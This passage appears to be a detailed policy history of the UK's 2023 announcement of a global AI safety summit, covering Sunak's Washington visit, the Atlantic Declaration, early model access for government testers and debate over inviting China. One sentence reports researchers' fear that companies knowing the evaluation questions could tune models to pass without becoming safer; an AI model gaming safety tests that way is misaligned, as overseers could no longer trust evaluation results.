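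The trouble came from his answer to a question about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He then returned to biological weapons and cyber attacks, and said the models he expected in two years' time could create threats that would "kill many humans – not all humans".

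Clifford was estimating what people might be able to do with AI by 2025, not predicting that they would do it. He placed a separate two-year figure, for computers to overtake human intelligence, at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Both distinctions were easy to miss in the coverage. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* used the first figure, while RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser* used the second. The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023) shortened the story to "AI human threat by 2025" and listed it first for 6 June. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* reversed his answer about extinction, reporting that he put the chance at zero.

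Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET. In a post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the short-term and long-term risks were real and it was right to think urgently about reducing them, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance".

Clifford's correction was reasonable, but he had supplied both the number and the phrase about killing many humans, and most of the headlines kept the word "could". His claim about weapons recipes was also stronger than the published evidence on chatbots, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. He may have been thinking of specialised scientific software, though he did not mention any in the reported parts of the interview.

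No 10 probably didn't plan the interview as preparation for the summit announcement two days later, since Clifford disowned the coverage. He also said in the interview that national governments could not regulate AI production on their own and that the rules would have to be global. This was the part closest to the government's plans, but it attracted less attention.

The government sounded calmer the next day. Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, told a conference held by the trade body TechUK that AI could lead to a dystopia or a utopia. He said people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing in medical research and on climate change. The prime minister's spokesman told reporters that the government was "not complacent" about the risks, and immediately added that AI offered significant opportunities. Meanwhile,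 Labour's digital spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, wanted a much firmer approach that would require companies to have a licence to build advanced models, as they do for medicines and nuclear power.

### How the government's wording changed

The UK government had mentioned existential risk before the extinction-risk statement came out. The white paper did so once in March, and the government listed "existential threats" in its joint statement with the company heads six days before the warning.

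After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May, Sunak could compare the danger of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which every voter understood, and credit the comparison to experts. He did so with broadcasters the same day. That October he quoted the sentence word for word in a speech reprinted as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, just after describing a loss of control over AI as one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases".

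Not all ministers adopted the statement's language. Smith's department left it out on 2 June, and on 6 June Scully warned against dwelling on the end of humanity. But No 10 used it on 7 June in the press release announcing the summit, where it said that dozens of leading experts had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

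## Consultation with Washington and the announcement of 7 and 8 June

Sunak had said at the G7 summit in Hiroshima that Britain was in a natural position to lead on AI safety. He could do little to achieve that without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are based. Less than three weeks after the summit, he made his first official visit to Washington as prime minister, but the Americans already had another partner for talks on AI rules.

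### Talks that Britain was not part of

That partner was the European Union. The two sides met in the Trade and Technology Council, where twelve members of the European Parliament had wanted officials to prepare a summit of their own. The council covered AI, data flows, cyber harms and global supply chains. *Democratic digital governance needs UK and its allies*, a 2022 paper from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the council. British ministers had championed several of the council's subjects elsewhere, including AI governance and technical standards.

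Technical standards matter commercially because companies that sell in many countries design their products to meet them. A standard might set out, for example, how to test whether an AI system is accurate or secure. A government that had no part in writing the standard has to accept it or put its own exporters at a disadvantage.

The council held its fourth ministerial meeting in Swedish Lapland at the end of May, about a week before Sunak flew to Washington. The American secretaries of state and commerce attended, according to Hendrix's *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (2023). The two sides promised closer cooperation on AI standards and said they would work on new technologies "with like-minded partners". Britain, which might have hoped to count as one of these partners, was not included in the meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role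 for UK* (2023).

According to Fox News, Politico reported in March that the Biden administration had quietly rebuffed repeated British requests for more dialogue on AI standards. The two governments did have a formal dialogue on technology and data, in which senior officials had agreed to work more closely on AI technical standards and on tools for trustworthy AI. The International Trade Administration, part of the US commerce department, said this would include joint research and that the officials would review progress every quarter. The British probably wanted more frequent or more political talks, and people who wanted a bigger role had a reason to call the existing arrangement inadequate.

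Britain had left the EU and so could not join the council, whose two members were the EU and the United States, but it could invite both to a meeting of its own.

### A watchdog, a laboratory and a summit

By the first days of June, several days before the government announced the summit, newspapers were reporting what Sunak planned to suggest to Biden. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, summarises an article that mentioned both a watchdog and an international summit. The article says that Sam Altman had met Sunak "last week", which dates it to the week after 24 May.

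On Saturday 3 June the Times reported that No 10 was considering a global AI authority in London, according to NDTV's *Rishi Sunak Considers Global AI Watchdog To Oversee Threats*. The Financial Times reported a proposal for a "CERN for AI", and Politico reported the summit, citing two Whitehall officials and a government adviser. Fox News, relaying these reports, added that Sunak had reportedly discussed the idea with the three company heads at Downing Street in late May. TIME's sources later remembered him using that evening meeting to invite the three men to a summit. Their recollection is easier to believe because a similar account was published within about two weeks of the meeting.

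*Sunak Meets with Biden*, a note from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, presented the summit, the watchdog and the laboratory as the three parts of a "grand plan" and predicted a warm reception for them. The three proposals differed greatly in what they would have required of other countries.

The model for the watchdog was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It has 176 member countries, promotes nuclear safety standards and checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can do this because uranium and plutonium are scarce and physical, so a country can declare how much it has and an inspector can verify the amount. Altman had promoted an equivalent for AI, which would presumably have inspected the companies that train the largest models, tested the models against common standards and reported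 breaches to governments.

The comparison with nuclear material works better for the hardware than for the models. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the finished model is a computer file, and anyone who steals a copy can run it at a site unknown to inspectors. An agency would also have had to write its own standards, since in 2023 nobody knew how to certify that an advanced model was safe.

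Even with good tests, Sunak would have needed other governments to negotiate a treaty, pay for a permanent staff and give inspectors legal powers. The United States would have had to let an international body examine some of its most valuable companies, and the Senate would have had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote. China would have had to join for the watchdog to be as global as the IAEA. Sunak wanted to act within months, but the IAEA was not set up until 1957, although President Eisenhower himself had proposed it in December 1953.

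The laboratory had a vaguer design. CERN, created in 1954, lets European countries share the cost of physics equipment that none of them would want to buy alone, and supporters of an AI version thought governments could share the cost of computing power in the same way. Chatham House said this kind of international research coalition was an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. But people used the CERN label for different things. The Wilson Center described a research body under the auspices of CERN itself. Hogarth had written about eventually turning the leading AI companies into something like CERN. Tony Blair and William Hague, who proposed their Sentinel laboratory the following week, wrote that it would "loosely resemble a version of Cern for AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*.

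The laboratory's cost would have depended heavily on its purpose. A centre that only tested other people's models could have been fairly small. One that built its own would have needed billions of pounds over many years, and would have had to recruit researchers whom the companies paid far more. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who had advised the American company C3 AI, liked the CERN model because it offered a "very controlled environment", according to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*. CERN is a strange example of that, since it publishes its results for anybody to use. A laboratory for dangerous AI models would have had to keep some of its results secret, including from some of the governments paying for it.

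A summit needed little more than a host, a venue and guests for a day or two. The governments attending would not have to change their laws, contribute money or accept inspections, and they could keep any joint statement mild enough for everyone to sign. As host, Sunak could also choose the subject and the guests, which Britain could not do in the American–European talks. The main risk was embarrassment if the United States sent a junior official and other governments followed its example, so Sunak needed above all to secure senior American attendance early.

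People around Sunak seem to have understood that a new institution would have to wait. Information Age reports that an unnamed ally of his told the Financial Times the government wanted to start by "agreeing a joint approach" with other countries, which did not rule out an agency later. A British minister was keener on an agency, telling the Times that Britain would be "the best place" for it, as NDTV reported. A summit was the only one of the three ideas that Sunak could announce during a two-day visit and deliver that year, and leaders could still discuss an agency or a laboratory there.

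### The American agenda

On 30 May, the day the extinction-risk statement came out, Sunak told broadcasters that he would raise AI with Biden. The White House published its agenda for the visit the same day. *Statement by White House Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), archived by the American Presidency Project, lists Ukraine, energy security, climate change, the economic relationship and Northern Ireland, but not AI.

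Six days later a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, for a preview. According to The American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he talked about Ukraine and who should next lead NATO, a job Sunak wanted for his defence secretary, Ben Wallace. Kirby did not mention AI either.

By the afternoon of Wednesday 7 June, technology had been added to the list. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre said the two leaders would discuss their countries' "joint" leadership on critical and emerging technologies. A reporter asked whether Biden thought the world needed an AI watchdog and would support one. Jean-Pierre answered that AI had to develop responsibly, with protection for Americans' privacy, and mentioned a recent meeting between the vice-president and four chief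 executives. Another reporter asked whether Biden was comfortable with Britain leading on AI. Both times she declined to pre-empt the leaders' conversation.

She gave much the same reply that afternoon about a trade deal and NATO, so her caution was not a snub to the British. But hours before Sunak's announcement, no American official had publicly supported the watchdog, the laboratory or the summit.

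### The release of 7 June

The UK government dated its press release Wednesday 7 June but wrote that Sunak and Biden would meet at the White House "today", although they met on Thursday. Officials probably wrote the text for Thursday's newspapers. Today in the Markets' *Britain to host first global AI regulation summit in autumn* also reports that Sunak announced the summit on Thursday, after his talks with Biden. The British therefore seem to have planned the announcement and the American response as a single piece of news, even though their official dates are a day apart.

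In the summary at the top of its announcement, the government said that countries, technology companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI" at the summit. Further down, it said they would "consider" the risks of AI, including those of frontier systems, and discuss how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. The summit would also be a "platform" for countries to develop a shared approach. Agreeing safety measures is a much bigger promise than discussing risks, and anyone who read only the summary would have expected an agreement.

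The government was equally vague about the timing. It promised only "this autumn", and the Reuters report in Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) noted that it gave no date. The government did not name a city either, although some earlier press reports had mentioned London. Downing Street said the guests would come from "like-minded countries" but named none that had accepted, and Sunak's spokesperson said invitations would go out "at the appropriate time". Today in the Markets reported that China was likely to be excluded.

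The release came closest to naming a participating country when it discussed the United States. It said Sunak and Biden would "take a coordinated approach" to the opportunities and challenges of new technology. British and American officials also told Reuters that the leaders would coordinate their approaches with economic security in mind. These statements suggested American involvement, but the government did not say on Wednesday that the United States would attend.

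The government took care to fit the summit in with other diplomacy, saying the work would build on discussions at the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI. In July the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on what AI meant for international peace and security. Today in the Markets nevertheless called the summit "a British initiative" that would run alongside the G7's Hiroshima process, and Sunak did not need the other members' permission to hold it.

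Much of the rest of the announcement promoted Britain. The government ranked the country third in the world in AI, after the United States and China, and said the industry was worth £3.7 billion a year and employed 50,000 people. It also said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to respond "more quickly and agilely". Tech Monitor pointed out, however, that Britain had been shut out of the Trade and Technology Council since Brexit.

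The government also praised its March white paper as a "blueprint for the safe and responsible development of AI", a generous description of a policy that had mostly aimed to encourage innovation. But Politico reported the same week, citing people in the AI industry, that civil servants were "no longer pushing the vision set out in the white paper", a claim Tech Monitor repeated. The Daily Mail had reported on 27 May that Sunak thought the white paper out of date. Neither Politico nor the Daily Mail named a source, and the government showed no sign in public of giving up its policy.

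Five company executives supplied quotations. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the summit would play a "critical role" in bringing together government, industry, academia and civil society, though the government's list of participants did not include civil society. Dario Amodei of Anthropic commended Sunak for "bringing the world together to find answers" and added that an enormous amount of safety work remained. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK thought AI would need the kind of multilateral agreement that Sunak was proposing, though Sunak had proposed a meeting and not said what the agreement would contain. Marc Warner of Faculty said Britain was perfectly placed to provide technological leadership and encourage international collaboration.

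Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the American data company Palantir, did not mention the summit in his remarks. The government included them because Palantir was making Britain its European headquarters for AI development. The company already employed more than 800 people in the country, nearly a quarter of its workforce. Karp's remarks were printed among those of the summit's backers, so it was easy to mistake Palantir for one of them, as Tech Monitor did.

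The release did not quote Altman, although the government mentioned OpenAI's new London office and its choice of Faculty as a technical partner. His absence may have been an accident of timing. The release also did not quote American officials, other governments, universities or charities. The summit's only outside supporters in the release were the companies whose products it would examine, which made the summit look from the start like something Sunak had arranged with them.

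The last part of the package was scholarships. Britain would pay for 50 Marshall scholarships a year, an increase of 25 per cent, for Americans to study in the United Kingdom. It would also fund five new Fulbright scholarships a year, on top of the existing 25, concentrated on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The summit was by far the largest item in the package.

### "That mid-size country"

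Reporters in Washington asked Sunak why anybody should listen to a "mid-size country" about AI regulation. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* has the fullest version of his reply. He said Britain was the only country apart from the United States to have brought together the three leading companies with large language models, and that he had held "quite a substantive, strategic discussion" with them about regulation. "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," he said. He doubted that many Western countries other than the United States had more expertise and talent, and called Britain "the natural place to lead the conversation."

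Today in the Markets reported that Sunak "bristled" at the question. Bloomberg reported that in a BBC interview the same day he denied that British influence was declining and cited the number of AI companies in Britain, the money invested in them and the quality of British research.

This argument was partly sound. Britain did have an unusual number of AI researchers, and Sunak's meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had shown that the companies would come when he called. But two of the three companies were American and the third belonged to an American group, so their cooperation gave Britain less leverage than Sunak implied. The meeting also did not show that other governments would accept a British lead. ITV noted that talks between the United States and the EU were already quite advanced, a concern that only Biden could answer.

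### What Biden endorsed

Biden and Sunak met on Thursday morning. In front of reporters in the Oval Office, Biden called AI "something you know a lot about" and said he wanted to hear Sunak's views on it, according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). Neither man mentioned the summit before the cameras left.

Biden and Sunak held a press conference that afternoon, and The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) has the full transcript. In his prepared opening remarks, Biden grouped AI with semiconductors and quantum computing as technologies that the two countries would develop safely and together, but he again did not mention a summit. Sunak said that he and the president had "agreed to work together on AI safety, including multilaterally", and then, in a separate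 sentence, that Britain looked forward to hosting the summit. He did not say that Biden had agreed to Britain hosting it.

An American reporter asked Sunak what the two countries were doing to protect elections from AI-generated disinformation, and why regulating AI should go any better than the world's efforts on climate change. Sunak said nothing specific about elections. On climate, he pointed to the annual UN conferences, where countries work together on emissions, funding and research, and said leaders should bring "that same spirit of urgency" to AI. He said the extinction-risk statement was a reminder to work quickly. He also recommended a new essay by an American venture capitalist on the benefits of the technology.

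Biden's endorsement came when Chris Mason of the BBC asked him why he would not agree to a full trade deal with Britain. Biden talked about minerals and batteries, then said AI could help cure cancer but could also do great damage if nobody controlled it. He said he had met the leaders of the industry, and they were worried about it getting out of hand. He continued, "we're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall". He described the effort as "putting together a proposal—a group of nations" to work out how to deal with the problem.

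A little later Biden made the point more weakly, saying he looked to Britain to "help lead". He said there was no country he trusted more to negotiate a way through, and that he and Sunak were "in lockstep". He was plainly improvising. He corrected himself several times, and said he was overstating his case when he called for watermarks on everything AI produced. He never used the word "summit", but "this fall" almost certainly refers to it.

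This public gesture helped Sunak a great deal. On Thursday the American president said he was looking to Britain to lead, a day after reporters had asked why anyone should listen to it. But it is hard to find a commitment in his words, because a "proposal" from "a group of nations" could mean a communiqué, a set of rules or a new organisation.

The written commitment is in the UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration*, a joint plan for economic partnership that the two leaders issued the same day. Two of its five parts mention AI. The part on critical technologies includes specific projects for quantum research, telecommunications, synthetic biology and semiconductors, but its only line on AI is about accelerating cooperation on safe and responsible development. The summit appears in the part on digital policy, between an arrangement for transatlantic data transfers and a plan for privacy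 research.

There the United States "welcomes the Prime Minister's plans" for the summit and "commits to attend at a high level". This was what Sunak most needed. The two governments did not define "high level", so Biden had not promised to come himself, and in November he sent Vice-President Kamala Harris. They also described the plans as the prime minister's, and the United States had accepted an invitation rather than agreed to co-host.

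The two governments expected the summit to produce "targeted, rapid international action" on safety and security in the most advanced AI. This was narrower than the G7's programme, and it gave Sunak American support for concentrating on the most powerful models. But the declaration does not mention extinction, and in it the two governments also welcomed work by the UN, the Council of Europe, the standards bodies and the G7. They agreed on "the need to go further" without saying that the summit would be the only way to do so.

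The passage ends with two lines about the United States alone, which had "taken strong action to promote responsible innovation" and was working on its own comprehensive approach to AI's risks and opportunities, on which it would consult companies, researchers, civil society and allies. The Americans thus welcomed a British meeting while keeping their freedom to set their own rules first. Biden used that freedom in the week of the summit, when he signed an executive order on security standards and privacy protections for new AI tools, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported.

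The watchdog and the laboratory are not in the AI passages of the declaration, and Biden did not mention either at the press conference. The leaders may still have discussed them in private. Sunak had not dropped the watchdog. Four days later he was preparing to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation as well as its intellectual home, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). But of the three ideas reported before the trip, only the summit had written American support.

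The British were restrained in describing the US support they had won. The UK government's press release of 8 June, *UK and US launch first-of-its kind economic partnership*, lists the summit third among the measures, describes it as "welcomed by the US", and omits the promise of high-level attendance. White House and Downing Street officials were to meet twice a year to follow up the declaration as a whole. At one of the later meetings, the two national security advisers counted a memorandum of understanding on AI safety among the declaration's results, according to the UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*.

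### How much notice Washington had

No American official is known to have said publicly when the administration first heard about the summit or how long it had to consider the idea. The documents allow only a rough estimate.

American officials must have seen the plan before Biden and Sunak met on Thursday, because they had to agree the text of the declaration. Its similarity to Wednesday's British press release suggests that they had seen the British description of the summit too. The press release said the summit would "bring together key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" to agree measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". The declaration said it would bring together "key countries, as well as leading technology companies and researchers", with a view to "exploring safety measures to evaluate and monitor risks from AI".

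The change from "agree" to "exploring" may have come from the negotiation. American officials had a reason to prefer the weaker verb, since they were still working out their own policy and would not have wanted to promise an agreement at another country's meeting. A careful British drafter could equally have made the change, and no earlier draft is public.

The White House did not mention AI on 30 May or 5 June, but this is only weak evidence that the British raised the summit at the last moment. The statement of 30 May left out critical minerals too, although the two governments opened negotiations on them nine days later, and officials do not usually reveal a visit's announcements in advance. A promise to attend at a high level also has to pass through several offices, and British newspapers were reporting the summit by about 3 June at the latest. The Americans therefore probably had at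 least several days' notice, and perhaps a couple of weeks. That was enough time to accept an invitation and adjust the wording, and nothing published so far suggests that they had a larger part in the idea.

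## First reactions and what was still undecided at the end of June

Sunak returned from Washington with an American promise to attend the summit, but no date, venue or agenda. British technology companies and Conservative MPs mostly welcomed the plan. Critics in Brussels, universities and the Labour Party objected less to holding a meeting than to Britain's claim to lead.

### The welcome

Joanna Shields, chief executive of the drug discovery company BenevolentAI, said she was "delighted" about the summit because there was "limited opportunity to take action" on regulating AI. Poppy Gustafsson, who ran the cybersecurity company Darktrace, was pleased for a different reason, telling Alliance News that Britain was looking to "capitalise on the tremendous opportunities". Because nobody yet knew what the summit would decide, supporters could easily hold both views.

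Matt Warman, a Conservative former minister whose brief had included AI, opened a House of Commons debate on AI on 29 June. He welcomed the summit "hugely" and hoped that academics, MPs and the wider public would be involved. Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the science committee, made the fullest case for it. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, he said that AI does not respect national boundaries and that there was no point in Britain setting its own rules without trying to influence everyone else's. He added that hasty rules that other countries ignored could weaken the protection they were meant to give.

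Clark did not think disaster was close. He described much of the talk of catastrophe as speculative and asked people to choose their words carefully, an obvious reference to the headlines about Matt Clifford's television interview. His position showed that an MP could support the summit without accepting the extinction-risk statement.

### Whether other countries would follow

Dragoş Tudorache of the European Parliament said Britain was "late in the game". He is unlikely to have objected to a summit itself, since he had signed the April letter asking Washington and Brussels to convene one. But the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, while Britain had only a white paper.

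The government responded to the complaint about AI rules by saying that Britain had started early. Paul Scully, the technology minister, told MPs on 29 June that it had tried to stay "ahead of the curve". He cited £2.5 billion of investment since 2014, an agreement with the AI industry in 2018 and a national strategy in 2021. Most of that was money and planning, which did not address the complaint. Britain's better defence was that nobody had yet worked out how to regulate the most powerful models. The EU had proposed its law before ChatGPT existed and still had not finished it.

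David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute doubted the case for a new international body, though his doubts applied more to the proposed watchdog than to the summit. Scully told MPs that the summit "cannot be viewed in isolation" from the work of existing international bodies. But because so many were already active, the government still had to explain what another meeting would add.

In an article republished by the media law blog Inforrm, Albert Sánchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argued in more detail that other governments would not want Britain's model of AI regulation. Sunak was expected to offer one less "draconian" than the EU's but stricter than anything in the United States. Critics had called the white paper lax, outdated and short of detail, and even the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator that would have to apply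 it, had pointed out shortcomings. Other countries could look instead to the EU for binding law or to Japan for the principles it had developed in 2019. The United States and the EU had also just set up three joint expert groups on AI, and Sánchez-Graells could not see what Britain would bring to them.

He suspected that Sunak's real aim was to help British companies. He described the Foundation Model Taskforce as a push for a "British ChatGPT" and argued that a country trying to catch up with its rivals would like to influence the standards they all had to meet. He also doubted that ministers were sincerely worried about safety, because they had neglected discrimination by algorithms and their data protection bill, in his view, threatened individual rights. He advised the government to rewrite the white paper and the bill before trying to lead anyone else.

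Sánchez-Graells went too far in writing that experts were united in putting the risk of human extinction from AI "close to zero", shortly after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had signed the extinction-risk statement. But his argument about the British model does not depend on that claim, and Scully's reply to critics of the white paper was weak. He said the policy "remains very much in date because of its flexibility", and that developers, business users and funders had praised it when the government consulted more than 130 organisations. Companies may well like light rules, but that gives a foreign government little reason to copy them. Sunak's stronger position was that guests at a summit did not have to adopt the host's laws.

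Participating countries did have to accept Britain as host, and a British official admitted in private that France would not accept British leadership. The remark comes from one anonymous official, and it is unclear whether France would have refused to attend or only refused to follow Britain's lead. Biden's support could not solve the problem in either case. France already had a say in international talks on AI through both the G7 and the EU, and did not need Britain to set up a third set of talks.

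### Labour's position

Labour criticised the government's domestic AI policy, calling its AI strategy "already out of date", but did not oppose the summit. Lucy Powell was already calling for AI developers to be licensed. She told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by Fox News, that her main concern was "the lack of any regulation of the large language models" on which other companies built their products.

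Powell struggled to defend this on the BBC's *World at One* while Sunak was in Washington. Isabel Hardman of the Spectator reported that the presenter asked why Labour had said so little about AI before, and whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted. Hardman thought Labour needed a stronger argument than that it would do the same things better. The two parties did differ on licensing at least, because the government had no plan to require any company to get permission before training a model.

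Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, spoke at London Tech Week on 13 June, the day after Sunak. LBC's *Put 'public good' at heart of AI and new tech* (2023) reported that his office had told reporters he would warn of growing inequality if AI did not serve the "public good". Computer Weekly reported that, when asked about the summit, he agreed with the government that AI was very important for Britain but said his big concern was regulation. He said Britain had some "piecemeal" rules for medicine, law and finance but was "nowhere near where we need to be". According to Tech Monitor, he told delegates that Labour would probably want "something broader" than the government's principles, but he did not say what it would contain.

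Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour technology spokeswoman, was blunter in the debate on 29 June. Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a copy of the official record, records her complaint that the white paper's "test and learn" approach meant "hurt first, fix later". She said Sunak had met chief executives and announced a summit but had done little to reassure working families about their jobs. She asked Scully whether the government had considered regulating foundation models immediately. Scully called her speech "word soup" and defended the white paper's flexibility, but did not answer her question.

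### De Zoete and the speech of 12 June

On 9 June, the day after Sunak's talks with Biden, the press reported that Henry de Zoete would be Sunak's adviser on AI. De Zoete was a technology entrepreneur with long experience of Conservative politics. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, describes him as a former special adviser to Michael Gove at the education department and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU. De Zoete had worked closely with Dominic Cummings in both jobs.

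The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* records that de Zoete had sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, since 2020. That may explain why Dunn dates his arrival in Downing Street to 2022, months before anyone reported his AI job. The profile also credits him with leading Britain's whole approach to AI, including the summit, but Clifford says that he himself led the summit's preparations. The two men may have divided the work.

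Three days later Sunak opened London Tech Week with a speech written mainly for investors. *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) discusses unicorns (young private companies worth over $1 billion), visas and tax before AI. Sunak said the pioneers of AI were warning about dangers to "our values and freedoms through to the most extreme risks of all". He planned to lead on safety research at home and cooperation abroad, and to use AI to improve public services.

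Sunak cited the taskforce's £100 million as funding for safety research and said Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He had announced this money in April, mainly to build British capability. Ministers had not added any money for safety, but Sunak had now publicly committed the taskforce to safety research.

Discussing cooperation, Sunak again compared the summit to the UN climate conferences. The comparison was generous, because those conferences are held under a treaty and almost every country attends, while the summit was a single event planned for the autumn. He also said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".

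Alliance News took this as a bid to host a global regulator, a natural reading after the reports about a watchdog and because "geographical home" suggested a physical institution. But Sunak did not propose a regulator in the speech, and The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that he gave no details of new regulation. His offer to host global rules also came less than three months after his government had rejected a new AI regulator for Britain.

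Sunak ended his speech with the inventor Charles Babbage, who thanked the chancellor in the 1830s for funding his difference engine, a forerunner of the computer. Sunak praised the government of the day for its courage in backing the machine for a decade, but did not mention that Babbage never finished it.

### "Early or priority access"

The most important news in the speech was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The government would use this access to develop better evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. According to TIME, no other government had such an agreement with the leading companies.

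The promise of "early or priority access" to AI models was loosely worded. "Early" access suggests that officials would see a model before the public did, in time to warn about it, while "priority" access could mean only that they would be among the first to get it once it was on sale. Because Sunak joined the two with "or", a company could offer either and keep its promise. He did not say which models the promise covered, how long the testers would have, or what would happen if they found something alarming. The promise was also voluntary, and no British law would have let the government demand access.

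Journalists immediately noticed that details of the model-sharing plan were missing. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* said it was unclear what data the companies would share. Tech Monitor, whose article the New Statesman republished, asked all three companies how access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating, but it did not answer the question.

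Downing Street did not know either. TIME reported in 2025 that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that when Sunak gave the speech a small team in No 10 was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. First, they did not know whether Britain would get the models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Testers who have the weights can study the model from the inside and retrain it, for example to find out what it would do without its safeguards, rather than only typing in questions and reading the answers. But anyone who has the weights can also copy the model, so they are among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

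Officials also did not know whether they would test models on government computers or on the companies' own. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear or biological weapon, testers might need to compare its answers with secret information, which they could do safely only on secure government machines. If they used a model on company servers, the company's staff might be able to watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass without making it safer.

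The Next Web also raised a political objection. Britain had no AI law, so companies that worked closely with the government might influence how it approached the safety of their products. Early access could still give British officials knowledge that other European governments would have to wait for legislation to get. Both points are fair. The promise was worth having even in this form, because Sunak had told an audience of technology executives that the companies had agreed to it. It would have been embarrassing for them to deny that later, though they could still dispute what the promise meant.

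### Hogarth takes over the taskforce

On 18 June the government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce, two months after he published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". It introduced him as an entrepreneur who had founded the concert listings company Songkick and the investment fund Plural. He could make decisions without the usual layers of approval.

Hogarth's AI investments created a conflict of interest, especially his stake in Anthropic, whose models his staff were supposed to test. The government said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The measures would take effect when he started, with regular checks afterwards. The government did not publish a list of his holdings or say what would happen to his other AI investments, so outsiders could not judge whether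 the measures went far enough.

Hogarth's first task was safety research in the months before the summit, which would also inform work on international guardrails. He said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, still talked about using the technology "to deliver growth", so the taskforce had kept some of its original purpose.

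The announcement ended by saying that, as President Biden had noted, Britain was "well-placed to lead the international effort on AI safety". Biden had said in Washington that he was looking to Britain to lead. Sunak himself had described Britain as "well placed" when he spoke to broadcasters on the same trip.

### The argument about China

Downing Street had said that guests would come from "like-minded countries", and senior Conservatives objected within a day. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported that Tobias Ellwood, the defence committee chairman, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, the foreign affairs committee chair, thought Britain needed to understand China's abilities better and seek agreement on global standards. No 10 declined to comment. When David Davis told the Commons on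 29 June that a summit without China would be "a futile exercise", Clark agreed that Britain should seek a global consensus. In his reply, Scully did not mention whether to invite China, but said he wanted "the broadest possible coalition".

The Centre for the Governance of AI had meanwhile put the issue to a small workshop of experts. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several of them considered the summit a rare chance to include China, which did not belong to the G7 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A dangerous Chinese model could threaten every other country, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would probably only delay one. China was also more likely to accept rules it had helped write. If Britain waited until a later summit to include China, Chinese policy might already have hardened.

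One participant disagreed, emphasising that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Other governments might be less keen to attend, the guests would disagree more, and some subjects would be hard to discuss freely with Chinese officials present. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that smaller side meetings could partly solve this. They did not say which choice was right, but recommended asking the other likely guests. That would have been awkward for the British government, which had already promised them a summit of like-minded countries.

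### What was open on 30 June

More than three weeks after the announcement, the government had still not settled the following matters.

- It had not set a date. Scully was still saying "this autumn" on 29 June, and Sunak's speech had promised only "later this year".
- It had not named a venue. The Wilson Center expected the summit to be in London, but ministers had said only that it would be in the United Kingdom.
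- It had not published a guest list or said whether China would be on it. Places for universities and charities were also uncertain. A peer asked how the government would include them, along with people whom algorithms had harmed, and Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, replied on 21 June that "decisions are ongoing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Warman told MPs he hoped their own invitations were in the post.
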